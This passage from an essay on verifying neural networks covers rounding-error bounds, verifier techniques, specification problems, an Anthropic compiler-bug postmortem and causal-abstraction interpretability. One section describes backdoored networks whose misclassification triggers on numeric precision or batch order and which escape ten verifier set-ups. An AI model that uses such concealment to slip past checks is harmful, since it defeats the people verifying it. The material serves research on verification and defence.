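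A quantised network does not refine the original function, because its outputs differ. One can instead prove that the two networks choose the same answer for every input in some region. The method resembles the check of seL4's machine code. It combines both networks into one, and a solver searches for an input on which they disagree. This is hard to do for large networks. Elboher and colleagues note that verifying a network is NP-complete even in simple cases, and that solvers can take time exponential in the number of neurons. The combined network has twice as many neurons as the original.

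Integer addition has the advantage of giving the same result in any order, as long as the totals fit in the format. A network that calculates entirely in integers therefore has a single exact semantics, which its floating-point original lacks. Fixed-point arithmetic stores fractions as integers with a fixed scale, and its rounding error has a known bound. Szász and colleagues see it as a possible route to proofs that hold for deployed networks. Quantisation can thus make the deployed network easier to verify, even as it moves the network away from the function its developers trained.

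### How small errors add up

If the layers agree only approximately, the state relation has to become looser at each step. Suppose layer *i* adds an error of at most *e*ᵢ to its own output, and layer *j* can magnify a difference in its input by a factor of at most *L*ⱼ. If the activations entering layer *k* are off by at most *E*ₖ₋₁, the layer magnifies that error and adds its own:

*E*ₖ ≤ *L*ₖ*E*ₖ₋₁ + *e*ₖ.

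Applying this from the first layer to the last gives

total error ≤ the sum, over all layers *i*, of *e*ᵢ × (the product of *L*ⱼ for all later layers *j*).

Take an error of 0.01 in every layer and a factor of 2. After one layer the bound is 0.01. After two it is 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03, and after three it is 0.07. After thirty layers it is about 10.7 million. The factor matters far more than the size of the individual errors:

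| Largest magnification per layer | Bound after 3 layers | Bound after 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0175 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 10.7 million |

A network would reach the large figure if its layers each doubled their input and the errors all pointed the same way. Trained networks usually have much smaller errors, because the errors partly cancel and few differences grow by the maximum factor in every layer. This is why deep networks can run in 16 bits. But a proof can't assume that the errors cancel. It has to show that they do, or use bounds calculated for the particular network and a limited set of inputs.

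Halving all differences at every layer, as in the row for 0.5, would shrink errors, but it would also leave a network hardly able to tell its inputs apart. Two inputs that differed by 1 would be less than a billionth apart after thirty layers. Digital circuits can suppress errors in roughly this way because each logic gate only needs to correct small deviations from two permitted levels, pulling its output back towards 0 or 1 volt. Between those levels, gates magnify differences strongly, but a settled signal in a working circuit doesn't stay there. An ordinary activation can take any value in a range, so a slightly wrong value looks just like a correct one.

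### When the answer survives

Often only the final choice matters, not the exact scores. Suppose a network gives "pedestrian" a score of 3.0 and "cyclist" 2.8, and no score can be off by more than *E*. In the worst case the top score falls by *E* and the other rises by *E*. The order stays the same if 2*E* is less than the gap between them, that is, if

*E* < (highest score − second-highest score) / 2.

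Here *E* has to be below 0.1. With the three-layer bound of 0.07, "pedestrian" still scores higher in the worst case, 2.93 to 2.87. A fourth layer raises the bound to 0.15. The scores could then be 2.85 and 2.95, so the proof no longer guarantees the answer.

This condition can't hold for every input. If we gradually change an image of a pedestrian into one of a cyclist, the scores change gradually too, and at some point they are equal. Near that point, even a tiny error can change the answer. So we can prove that the running code gives the same answer as the equations for inputs with a sufficient gap, but not for all inputs.

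For a language model that always picks the most likely token, the condition must hold at every token. If two candidates are nearly tied, rounding can change the choice. The chosen token becomes part of the next input, so the inputs of the two runs then differ by a whole token, and the rest of their outputs may be quite different.

### Proofs that fail for the deployed network

Rounding can undermine proofs about networks. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) how to find inputs that violate the guarantees of two verifiers. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on where they run.

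In one demonstration, researchers took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The neuron controls a backdoor that makes the network misclassify images. One version of the network gets 98.11 per cent of the test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

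Other versions are sensitive to the order in which numbers are added. One of them, run in PyTorch on a GPU, has an accuracy of 98.11 per cent when it processes images in batches of ten but 0.11 per cent when it processes them one at a time, so a customer who tested it in batches would see nothing wrong.

Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to verifiers that are supposed to prove that small changes to an image can't change the answer. They tried ten set-ups, some of which used the same verifier on different hardware or at a different precision. All ten missed the backdoor that reacts to precision and the hardest of the backdoors that react to order, though the second of these never triggered in the environments Szász and colleagues tried.

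A verifier with more exact arithmetic or fewer bugs wouldn't help, because its proof would still be about the network's equations rather than the code that runs. Elboher and colleagues want verifiers to output proofs that an independent program can check, which protects against bugs in the verifier but doesn't change what is proved.

These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and an ordinary network is unlikely to contain a neuron that adds 1 to 2²⁴. If a network comes from a trusted developer, a proof with a reasonable margin probably still holds after deployment. The attack is more worrying for anyone who downloads weights from a stranger and relies on a verifier to show that they are safe. Milder failures can occur without a backdoor. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and others, who could make a network misclassify inputs just by changing the order of operations.

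A sound proof is possible if the environment is deterministic and the verifier accounts for its number format, rounding rules and order of additions. Many verifiers calculate a range meant to contain each activation. Szász and colleagues show for simple sums that such ranges contain the actual result if the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed program and rounds the ends of each range outwards. The proof then applies to one environment, so a new GPU or library may require a new proof.

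### A compiler error at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three separate bugs lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. One was in XLA, a compiler that translates programs for Google's TPU chips.

For each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible continuation. The server keeps only the most likely ones and picks among them at random. According to McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the model calculated these probabilities in bfloat16, but XLA could convert some operations to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Operations that should have agreed on the most likely token sometimes didn't, and that token could disappear from the list. (To see how precision can matter here, take two tokens with probabilities 0.4012 and 0.3998. In bfloat16 both round to the same number, while in 32 bits the first is clearly ahead.)

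In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a token that occasionally went missing. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in the routine that finds the most likely tokens. The routine was approximate by design and could make mistakes among the least likely tokens, which hardly matter. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely token.

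The error affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). It also affected Opus 3 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4. The error was hard to reproduce because the result could change depending on which operations ran before and after it, or whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop in quality partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company switched to an exact version of the routine and moved more operations to 32 bits, which reduced speed slightly.

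Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and, as InfoQ reports, already had "strict equivalence standards for model implementations". A proof about the computation graph would not have caught this error, because the compiler introduced it below the graph. Translation validation of the compiled routine could have caught it, if someone had specified which mistakes the approximate version was allowed to make. The routine may omit unlikely tokens but never the most likely one, which is much easier to specify than "pedestrian".

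### What faithful execution leaves open

With enough work, engineers can prove that running code executes a network's weights faithfully. If the number format and the order of operations are fixed, the code can match the network's equations exactly. Otherwise it matches them within a tolerance, and a property proved of the equations carries over to the code only if the proof leaves a margin larger than the error. TrainVerify adds a guarantee that the distributed program that produced the weights follows the intended training procedure, apart from rounding.

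A product can still get worse while its weights run correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced complaints about the programming tool Claude Code to three changes in the software around the model: a change to the default amount of reasoning, a caching optimisation that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction meant to shorten answers. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. Verified execution of the weights would not have prevented the decline in quality, because the changes affected what the model received and how much it reasoned.

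The same limit applies to the weights. All these proofs use the network's equations as the specification, so if the learned function fails to detect pedestrians in heavy rain, a verified implementation will fail to detect them too.

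## Specifying concepts that have no formal definition

Proving that the learned function itself does what people want requires a specification, which is easy to write for some networks.

### What people can state

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A much-studied research version consists of 45 small neural networks. Each network receives five numbers that describe the state of the two aircraft, such as the distance between them, and scores each of five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

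A requirement for such a network links a region of inputs to a set of outputs. One might require, for example, that whenever another aircraft is straight ahead, within a certain distance and approaching, the network never advises flying on unchanged. If *P* is the region of inputs and *Q* the set of unwanted outputs, the requirement is

for every *x* in *P*, *f*(*x*) is not in *Q*.

This works because distance and speed have exact meanings and the network receives them directly. As Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS*, ACAS Xu avoids the problem of perception, since the network does not have to find the other aircraft in an image.

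A proof covers only the requirements that people thought to write. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses the prototype's networks in a closed loop, where each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next input, and reports that the resulting system is unsafe.

A second kind of requirement, local robustness, also applies to images. Take an image *x*₀ and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ if

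class(*x*) = class(*x*₀) for every image *x* that differs from *x*₀ by at most ε in each pixel.

Nobody needs to define "pedestrian" to state this property, because it compares the network's answers with each other. So a network that misses a pedestrian in *x*₀ can still be robust there if it also misses the pedestrian in all the similar images.

A classifier can't be robust at every image, because its answer has to change somewhere between a picture of a pedestrian and a picture of an empty road. Robustness proofs therefore cover chosen images and the images very close to them.

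### How a verifier proves it

A region contains too many inputs to test, so many verifiers calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, in the neuron from earlier, *a* = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5), *x*₁ might lie between 2.9 and 3.1 and *x*₂ between 0.9 and 1.1. The sum is smallest when *x*₁ is smallest and *x*₂ is largest, which gives 5.8 − 1.1 + 0.5 = 5.2. It is largest in the opposite case, which gives 6.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 5.8. So *a* lies between 5.2 and 5.8 for every input in the region. These ranges become the inputs of the next layer, and the verifier continues to the output.

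The final range over-approximates the network because it contains every output the network can produce but may also contain others. Suppose a second neuron computes *b* = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂), which lies between 4.7 and 5.3, and the output is *a* − *b*. The true output is 0.5 for every input in the region. The ranges only show that it lies between 5.2 − 5.3 = −0.1 and 5.8 − 4.7 = 1.1, because they don't include the fact that *a* and *b* rise and fall together. This isn't enough to prove that the output is positive.

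One remedy is to split the region. If *x*₁ is at most 3, *a* lies between 5.2 and 5.6 and *b* between 4.7 and 5.1, so the output is at least 0.1. The other half gives the same bound, which completes the proof. When a neuron's sum may be positive or negative, a verifier can also split on its sign. Each split can double the number of cases, which is why large networks are hard to verify. The best tools reduce the need for splitting by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs.

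Another way to save work is to verify a smaller network in place of the original. In the method that Elboher and colleagues build on, the verifier removes neurons with similar ranges and replaces their contribution with a range. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes *c* = *a* + 3*d* + 2*e*, and *d* and *e* both lie between 0.9 and 1 throughout the region. The abstract network drops *d* and *e* and replaces 3*d* + 2*e* with the range from 4.5 to 5. For each input, it produces a range of outputs that always includes the original network's output.

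This is refinement again, with the abstract network as the higher layer. If *c* must stay below 11, the abstract network is enough to prove that it does, because *c* is at most 5.8 + 5 = 10.8. If the verifier finds a violation in the abstract network, it runs the same input on the original network. If the original behaves correctly, the abstraction was too coarse, and the verifier builds a more detailed one. The abstract network is valid only for the input region used to calculate the ranges.

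### How far the tools reach

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. The networks in the 2026 round varied widely, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

| Network | Weights | Numbers in one input |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
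| Convolutional networks for small images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16, for photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the requirement in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The second-place verifier, which two researchers had created with Claude Code in two months, solved 3,108.

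These results don't mean tools can prove much about every network with 138 million weights. Some of the VGG16 problems let only one pixel change. The transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly, because their designers shrank them to make verification possible. Llama 3, whose training plan TrainVerify checked, has nearly 3,000 times as many weights as VGG16.

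Making a network provably robust also seems to make it less accurate. One of the competition's networks for small photographs, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 in colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, classifies 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. A verifier could prove that 66 per cent of the images are classified correctly under every permitted change. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

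### The argument that the method stops here

A robustness proof for one photograph of a pedestrian does not cover the next pedestrian, who wears different clothes and walks in different light. People want a guarantee for all pedestrians. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asked what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and *VERIFAI* (2019) calls writing one "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The argument behind this pessimism has two premises:

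1. To guarantee that a network detects pedestrians, one needs a predicate on pixels that is true exactly when a pedestrian is present.
2. Nobody can write that predicate.

It follows that nobody can state the guarantee. Faster verifiers wouldn't help, because there would be nothing for them to prove.

A common defence of the second premise is that such a predicate would make the network unnecessary. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who could describe all stop signs in terms of pixels could program a detector from the description. But a definition need not yield a practical program. The rules of chess define exactly which positions are won, yet strong chess programs still use trained networks to judge positions. Similarly, one could define an image of a pedestrian as any image that the camera could produce from some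 scene containing a pedestrian. Given exact models of scenes and cameras, this definition is formal, but nobody could apply it by trying every scene.

Attempts to write the definition give the premise better support. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This is reasonable, but it refers to people and roads, and the network receives pixels. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) write a logical formula for one sufficient condition, that the image contains two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. The formula leaves out a person in a wheelchair, and it defines "pedestrian" through "leg" and "torso", which have no definition in pixels either.

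The pixels also may not be enough to determine whether a scene contains a pedestrian. A mannequin in a shop window and a person standing still behind the glass can produce the same image. *The missing link* (2021), which develops safety arguments for perception systems, represents the task as a function from each input to the correct output. No such function exists if one image can come from two scenes and only one of them contains a pedestrian. The definition based on possible scenes avoids this contradiction, but it would require the network to answer "pedestrian" whenever the image is completely black, because a pedestrian on an unlit road could produce that image.

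The second premise therefore holds, and for a stronger reason than people's inability to find the right words. The first premise is weaker, because some useful guarantees don't need the exact predicate.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest replacing the requirement with a stronger one that is easier to specify. A car that detects every obstacle also detects every pedestrian, and engineers can program obstacle detection with radar and laser sensors. This is enough for a car that only has to avoid pedestrians, but not when a collision is unavoidable and the car has to identify which of two obstacles is a person.

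Other requirements compare a network's outputs over time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) discusses the 2018 Uber accident in Tempe. The sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software kept changing how it classified her and so couldn't predict her path. A formal requirement can forbid an object from changing class between one frame and the next. This requirement doesn't need a definition of each class, but a network that consistently misclassifies a pedestrian as a cyclist also satisfies it.

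So the argument rules out a complete specification in terms of pixels but not every guarantee that protects pedestrians. Lacking a complete specification is still a serious problem for certification, because ISO 26262, the safety standard for automotive electronics and software, assumes that engineers can specify each component's safety requirements completely. Salay and Czarnecki calculate that without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods the standard recommends no longer apply, even if people can understand how the component works.

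### Substitutes for the missing predicate

Researchers have tried to replace "the image shows a pedestrian" with something exact. Each replacement changes what the word means, so a theorem can be true while the car still fails:

| Substitute | "Pedestrian" now means | The theorem holds, but the car misses |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dataset | An image in the set with that label | Someone unlike the people in the set |
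| Second network as judge | An image that the second network accepts | Someone both networks miss |
| Concepts from a vision-language model | An image whose internal representation resembles captions about pedestrians | Someone the network represents as a lamp post |
| Model of the scene and camera | Whatever the simulator draws as a pedestrian | Someone the simulator could not have drawn |

A dataset of labelled images is the easiest option to use, because one can run the network on every image. But a lookup table of the correct labels would also pass this test. Salay and Czarnecki note that a specification is valuable because it covers unlimited cases, and that datasets tend to contain too few of the rare situations that are most dangerous. Testing on new images gives a statistical estimate of the error rate, which is useful as long as a car using the network meets conditions like those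 in the images.

Adding regions around the examples helps a little. One benchmark in the 2026 competition is about recognising when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers reworded each question in many ways, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contains all the lists. The verifier has to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. A wording that nobody generated may lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

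Xie and colleagues use a second network, *g*, to decide whether a concept is present. For a car, the requirement might be that if *g* detects a stop sign, the driving network *f* slows down. This is an exact statement about two networks that existing verifiers can check. But *g* is part of the specification, not a middle layer, so people have to trust it. Xie and colleagues recommend training *g* on different data, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators could supply such networks. Even so, both networks may fail on the same things, such as wheelchairs if few appear in either set of training photographs. Choosing *g* also poses a practical dilemma. If it is small enough to verify and good enough to define stop signs, it could detect them in the car itself. If it is better than *f* because it is much larger, it is probably too large for the verifier.

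Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, take their concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of 512 numbers, and training makes the lists for an image and its caption point in similar directions. The direction for "wheels" is the average over several captions that mention wheels. Mangal and colleagues then fit a linear map, plus a constant, from the internal numbers of another image classifier to CLIP's. This lets them state requirements such as

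if the network answers "truck", then wheels > ears,

where "wheels > ears" means that the translated numbers point more towards "wheels" than towards "ears".

In their classifier, a large encoder turns an image into 512 numbers, and a single final layer turns these into scores for ten classes. The proof deals only with the final layer, so it takes seconds. It also needs a region of inputs. Ideally this region would cover all images that could really occur, but nobody knows how to define those either. Mangal and colleagues instead used boxes around the encoder's outputs for known images, and the requirements held only in small regions. Every requirement held in three of the 21 smallest boxes for trucks and cars, but each of those boxes contained a single point.

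Even a proof for a large region would leave the encoder unchecked. Mangal and colleagues show a photograph of a plane that the classifier calls a ship. CLIP classifies the photograph correctly, but when given the classifier's translated numbers, it also outputs "ship". The error arose in the encoder, which had already represented the plane as a ship before the final layer. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) traces about 40 per cent of ordinary misclassifications to the encoder, and about 90 per cent of misclassifications caused by deliberate small changes to the image.

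Hu and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the 2024 work, use the concepts to find faults and flag suspicious inputs while the network runs. Their monitor is correct about 80 per cent of the time. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) also uses vision-language models to test, explain and monitor perception networks. These uses suit the method better than proof does, because an imperfect definition of "wheels" can still help an engineer find a real fault.

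The remaining substitute puts the definition in the scene instead of the image. Girard-Satabin and colleagues include the simulator in the theorem. A configuration *s* lists what is in the scene, including the number and positions of the pedestrians, and the simulator *g* turns it into an image *g*(*s*). The requirement becomes

for every configuration *s*, the output *f*(*g*(*s*)) is correct for *s*.

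"Correct" is now easy to define, because *s* records where the pedestrians are. The theorem would cover every image the simulator can generate, including those nobody has generated. Girard-Satabin and colleagues proved a requirement of this kind for a toy driving problem. A realistic simulator, however, may have millions of parameters, and a verifier would have to reason about all of its code.

Some competition benchmarks show how much people have to simplify. In one, an indoor camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. In another, a trained network replaces the simulator. It generates an image of a car from a distance and four other numbers, and the verifier checks that a second network estimates that distance correctly. The proof therefore depends on how well the first network has learned what cars look like.

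Of the four substitutes, a scene model is closest to what engineers use for conventional systems, whose proofs also rely on a model of the hardware. Some proposals for safe AI extend this approach to model the wider world. But no manual specifies what can happen on a street the way one specifies what a processor may do.

### Does seL4 have the same problem?

Defenders of verified networks can reply that no specification is proved to be the right one, as Heiser concedes for seL4. They can argue that if the seL4 proofs still have value, so does a network proof that relies on an imperfect definition of "pedestrian".

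An important similarity is that in both cases people can narrow the gap, though not close it, by proving further properties they care about. The seL4 developers proved that their specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. Requirements about obstacles or consistency over time can similarly narrow the gap for a perception system.

The specifications of the seL4 kernel and a pedestrian detector differ in how their terms get their meaning. seL4's design defines a frame, its object for a page of user memory, as whatever the kernel has created as a frame, so no fact about the outside world could show that a region of memory the kernel treats as a frame isn't one. People can still discover that the rules for frames are inconvenient or unsafe, or that the specification differs from the manual, but they don't disagree about what a frame is. Pedestrians, however, existed before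 anyone designed a detector, so a formal definition of "pedestrian" can be wrong about actual people. As with seL4, the developers of a detector could prove the wrong properties, but they could also define the terms in those properties incorrectly.

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. "Confidentiality" also had a meaning before seL4, and the kernel's formal definition leaves out what a program can learn from timing. But experts could find that omission by reading the definition, and nobody can read a judge network with millions of weights in the same way.

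Whether a system can be formally specified depends on the concepts in its requirements, not on whether it is a neural network. The requirements for the ACAS Xu networks can be formalized, as seL4's can, because they are about distances and speeds. A pedestrian detector handwritten in C would still lack a formal definition of a pedestrian, and compiling it with CompCert would not supply one.

"Honest" is even harder to specify than "pedestrian", where one can look at the street to see whether the network was right. People usually call an answer honest if the speaker believes it, even if it is false. A specification of honesty would therefore have to compare what a model outputs with what it represents internally, which requires knowing which activations, if any, stand for its beliefs.

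## Causal abstraction: relating activations to concepts

The developers of CompCert and seL4 could write down a state relation because they had designed both layers. For a trained network, researchers have to guess an algorithm the network might be using, then look for a map from the activations to the algorithm's variables. Causal abstraction is the claim that the network and the algorithm match under this map, even when someone intervenes on the network's internal states.

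An activation can carry information that the network never uses. Researchers therefore intervene by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes. Networks are unusually well suited to this because, as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out, researchers can measure and change every activation exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy.

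The theory of causal abstraction predates its use on neural networks. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) traces it to 2017 work on the conditions under which two causal models of the same system agree. The motivating example was a model in which total cholesterol affects heart disease. Experiments seemed to show that raising the total could either increase or decrease the risk, because the total combines two kinds of cholesterol with different effects. The total describes a blood sample accurately, but "raise the total" is not a definite intervention. A concept can therefore summarise a system's states correctly and still fail as a variable in a causal account of it.

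### Swapping one intermediate value

Suppose a network computes *a* + *b* + *c*, and someone proposes that it first computes *s* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. In the proposed algorithm, *s* is 3 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 9 for the source input (4, 5, 6). If we run the algorithm on the base input but replace *s* with its value from the source, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. Without the replacement, the output is 6 for the base and 15 for the source.

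An interchange intervention does the same thing to the network. If the network stores *s* in one activation and *c* in another, the activations are (3, 3) for the base and (9, 6) for the source. Copying the first activation from the source gives (9, 3), and the network outputs 12, as the algorithm predicts. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

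Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the exact condition. Let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Then, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(run(network with *i*)) = run(algorithm with ω(*i*)).

This has the same form as Burch and Dill's condition for pipelined processors, α(next_circuit(*q*)) = next_instruction-set(α(*q*)). Both conditions require that translating and stepping give the same result in either order. For the adder, swapping the activation and running the network gives 12, and so does translating the swap into "set *s* to 9" and running the algorithm.

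A simulation proof follows steps that the system takes by itself, and its invariants exclude states that never occur, whereas an interchange intervention forces the network into a mixture of two runs. This is harmless for the adder, since (9, 3) is also the ordinary state for the input (4, 5, 3). In a large network, the mixture may be a state that no input produces.

### Finding a rotated variable

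Now take a second adder, which stores (*s* + *c*)/√2 in its first activation and (*s* − *c*)/√2 in its second. Its output is √2 times the first activation, so it gives the same answers as the first adder. Swapping the first activation now gives the wrong result:

| State | First activation | Second activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 6/√2 | 0 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 15/√2 | 3/√2 | 15 |
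| Base with the source's first activation | 15/√2 | 0 | 15 |
| Base with the source's *s* | 12/√2 | 6/√2 | 12 |

Swapping the second activation instead changes nothing. To get the last row, we undo the rotation (strictly, a rotation combined with a reflection) to recover *s* and *c* as separate numbers, swap *s*, and reapply the rotation. The alignment map is the function that translates the activations into *s* and *c*.

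For a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so researchers learn it with a method called distributed alignment search. They choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions that the variable may occupy, and start with an arbitrary rotation *R*. Let *P* be the operation that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to 0. For each pair of inputs, the new activations are

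*h*′ = *R*⁻¹(*Rh*_base − *PRh*_base + *PRh*_source).

The network then continues from *h*′. Training adjusts *R*, but not the network, so that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The researchers then measure the accuracy on new pairs.

Researchers have found plausible variables with this method. In one task, a network sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether both pairs have the same relation, "same" or "different". The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and his co-workers found no set of neurons in a trained network that matched this algorithm, but Geiger, Harding and Icard report that a rotation was enough to reveal the match. Geiger and his co-workers also scaled the method up to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, and found true-or-false variables for a simple numerical task.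 *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applied the method to how language models choose pronouns.

A rotation can only find a variable that occupies certain directions among the activations. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts do this, and it doesn't always hold. Some small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols use a direction to store which symbol appeared and the size of the activations to store its position, so no rotation separates the two. This is a good reason to allow more flexible maps, but allowing them creates a serious problem.

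### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any one-to-one function, a network matches every algorithm for the task it solves. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
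3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that makes the network produce it, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

These are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if activations are real numbers, the second almost surely holds for untrained transformers, the usual architecture of language models. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. The small adders above violate the second, since (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give *s* = 3 and *c* = 3. So we will consider a larger adder that keeps all its inputs distinct.

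The proof works by hiding a look-up table in the map. Suppose the base is input number 17 and the source is input number 42. The map translates the base's activations into (17, 17) and the source's into (42, 42), so each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. We declare that the first coordinate represents *s*, which is legitimate because the input determines *s*.

Swapping the first coordinate gives (42, 17). No ordinary run produces two different numbers, so we may choose which activations this pair stands for. The pair determines the algorithm's answer, since input 42 gives *s* = 9 and input 17 gives *c* = 3, which makes 12. We therefore choose activations for which the network outputs 12. Such activations exist by the third assumption, and since 12 wins without a tie, there is a whole region of them. The region contains uncountably many points and the other states use only countably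 many, so every mixed pair can have its own point.

Every swap now produces the right output. The proof repeats the construction layer by layer for networks whose variables lie in several layers. A different algorithm requires changing only the look-up table. The construction depends on the mixed states that ordinary runs never reach and that a simulation proof would have excluded.

### Perfect accuracy on random networks

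Proving that a map exists doesn't show that it can be learned, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps, built as invertible neural networks, and compared them with rotations.

On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked well in the early layers of a small network and much worse in the third. A flexible map was nearly perfectly accurate in every layer, so the poor result with rotations does not show that the network had finished using the two comparisons by the third layer. The same kind of map reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

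The experiments on language models used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the second clause repeats the first name or the second. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights:

- The flexible map achieved 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size.
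- It also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.
- In the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model begins to learn the task only around step 3,000.
- A rotation came close to perfect only once the largest model was fully trained.

The random models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover these results. A random network's activations still encode the names, because different inputs give different activations. Presumably the map reads the names and then writes activations that make the network output the right name. In that case the map solves the task, and the network does little more than pass information between the map's two halves.

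The problem became clear in a further test, where accuracy was low on test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences.

### Several algorithms for one network

Allowing only rotations doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Suppose a third adder stores *a*, *b* and *c* in separate activations and adds all three in one step. One rotation gives the coordinates (*a* + *b*)/√2, (*a* − *b*)/√2 and *c*. Swapping in the first coordinate's value from another input replaces *a* + *b* and leaves *c* unchanged, so the network passes every test for the algorithm that first computes *a* + *b*. Another rotation isolates *b* + *c*, and the network also passes every test for the algorithm that first computes *b* + *c*.

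Testing more informative pairs of inputs won't show which algorithm the network uses. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), the first algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12 and the second 1 + 14 = 15. The network matches both predictions, giving 12 under the first rotation and 15 under the second. One can argue that both descriptions are correct, since the output depends on any two of the numbers only through their sum, but then "the network first forms *a* + *b*" means much less than it seems to.

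Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide an explanation into the algorithm and its location in the network. They found experimentally that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match several places in it.

### Spurious links in linear maps

Until recently, a researcher could answer the theorem by allowing only linear maps, which can't contain a look-up table. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this restriction isn't enough.

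Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Yet a linear map can make it look as though the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

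Let *g* be the gender neuron, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let *m* be a number that the model does use to choose the verb, which is plural if *m* is above 0. For both singular subjects, *m* is −1. Choose a map with the coordinates *g* and *m* − *g*. For "man" these are −1 and 0. If we replace *g* with its value for "woman" and keep the second coordinate fixed, they become 1 and 0. Translating back gives *m* = 0 + 1 = 1, so the verb becomes plural. This happens only because the map connects *g* with *m*, which the model never does.

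Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. A parasite feature requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, and they prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough. In Pythia-1b, they trained a map that made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, although the model follows no such rule. The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates, and the effect persisted on new sentences.

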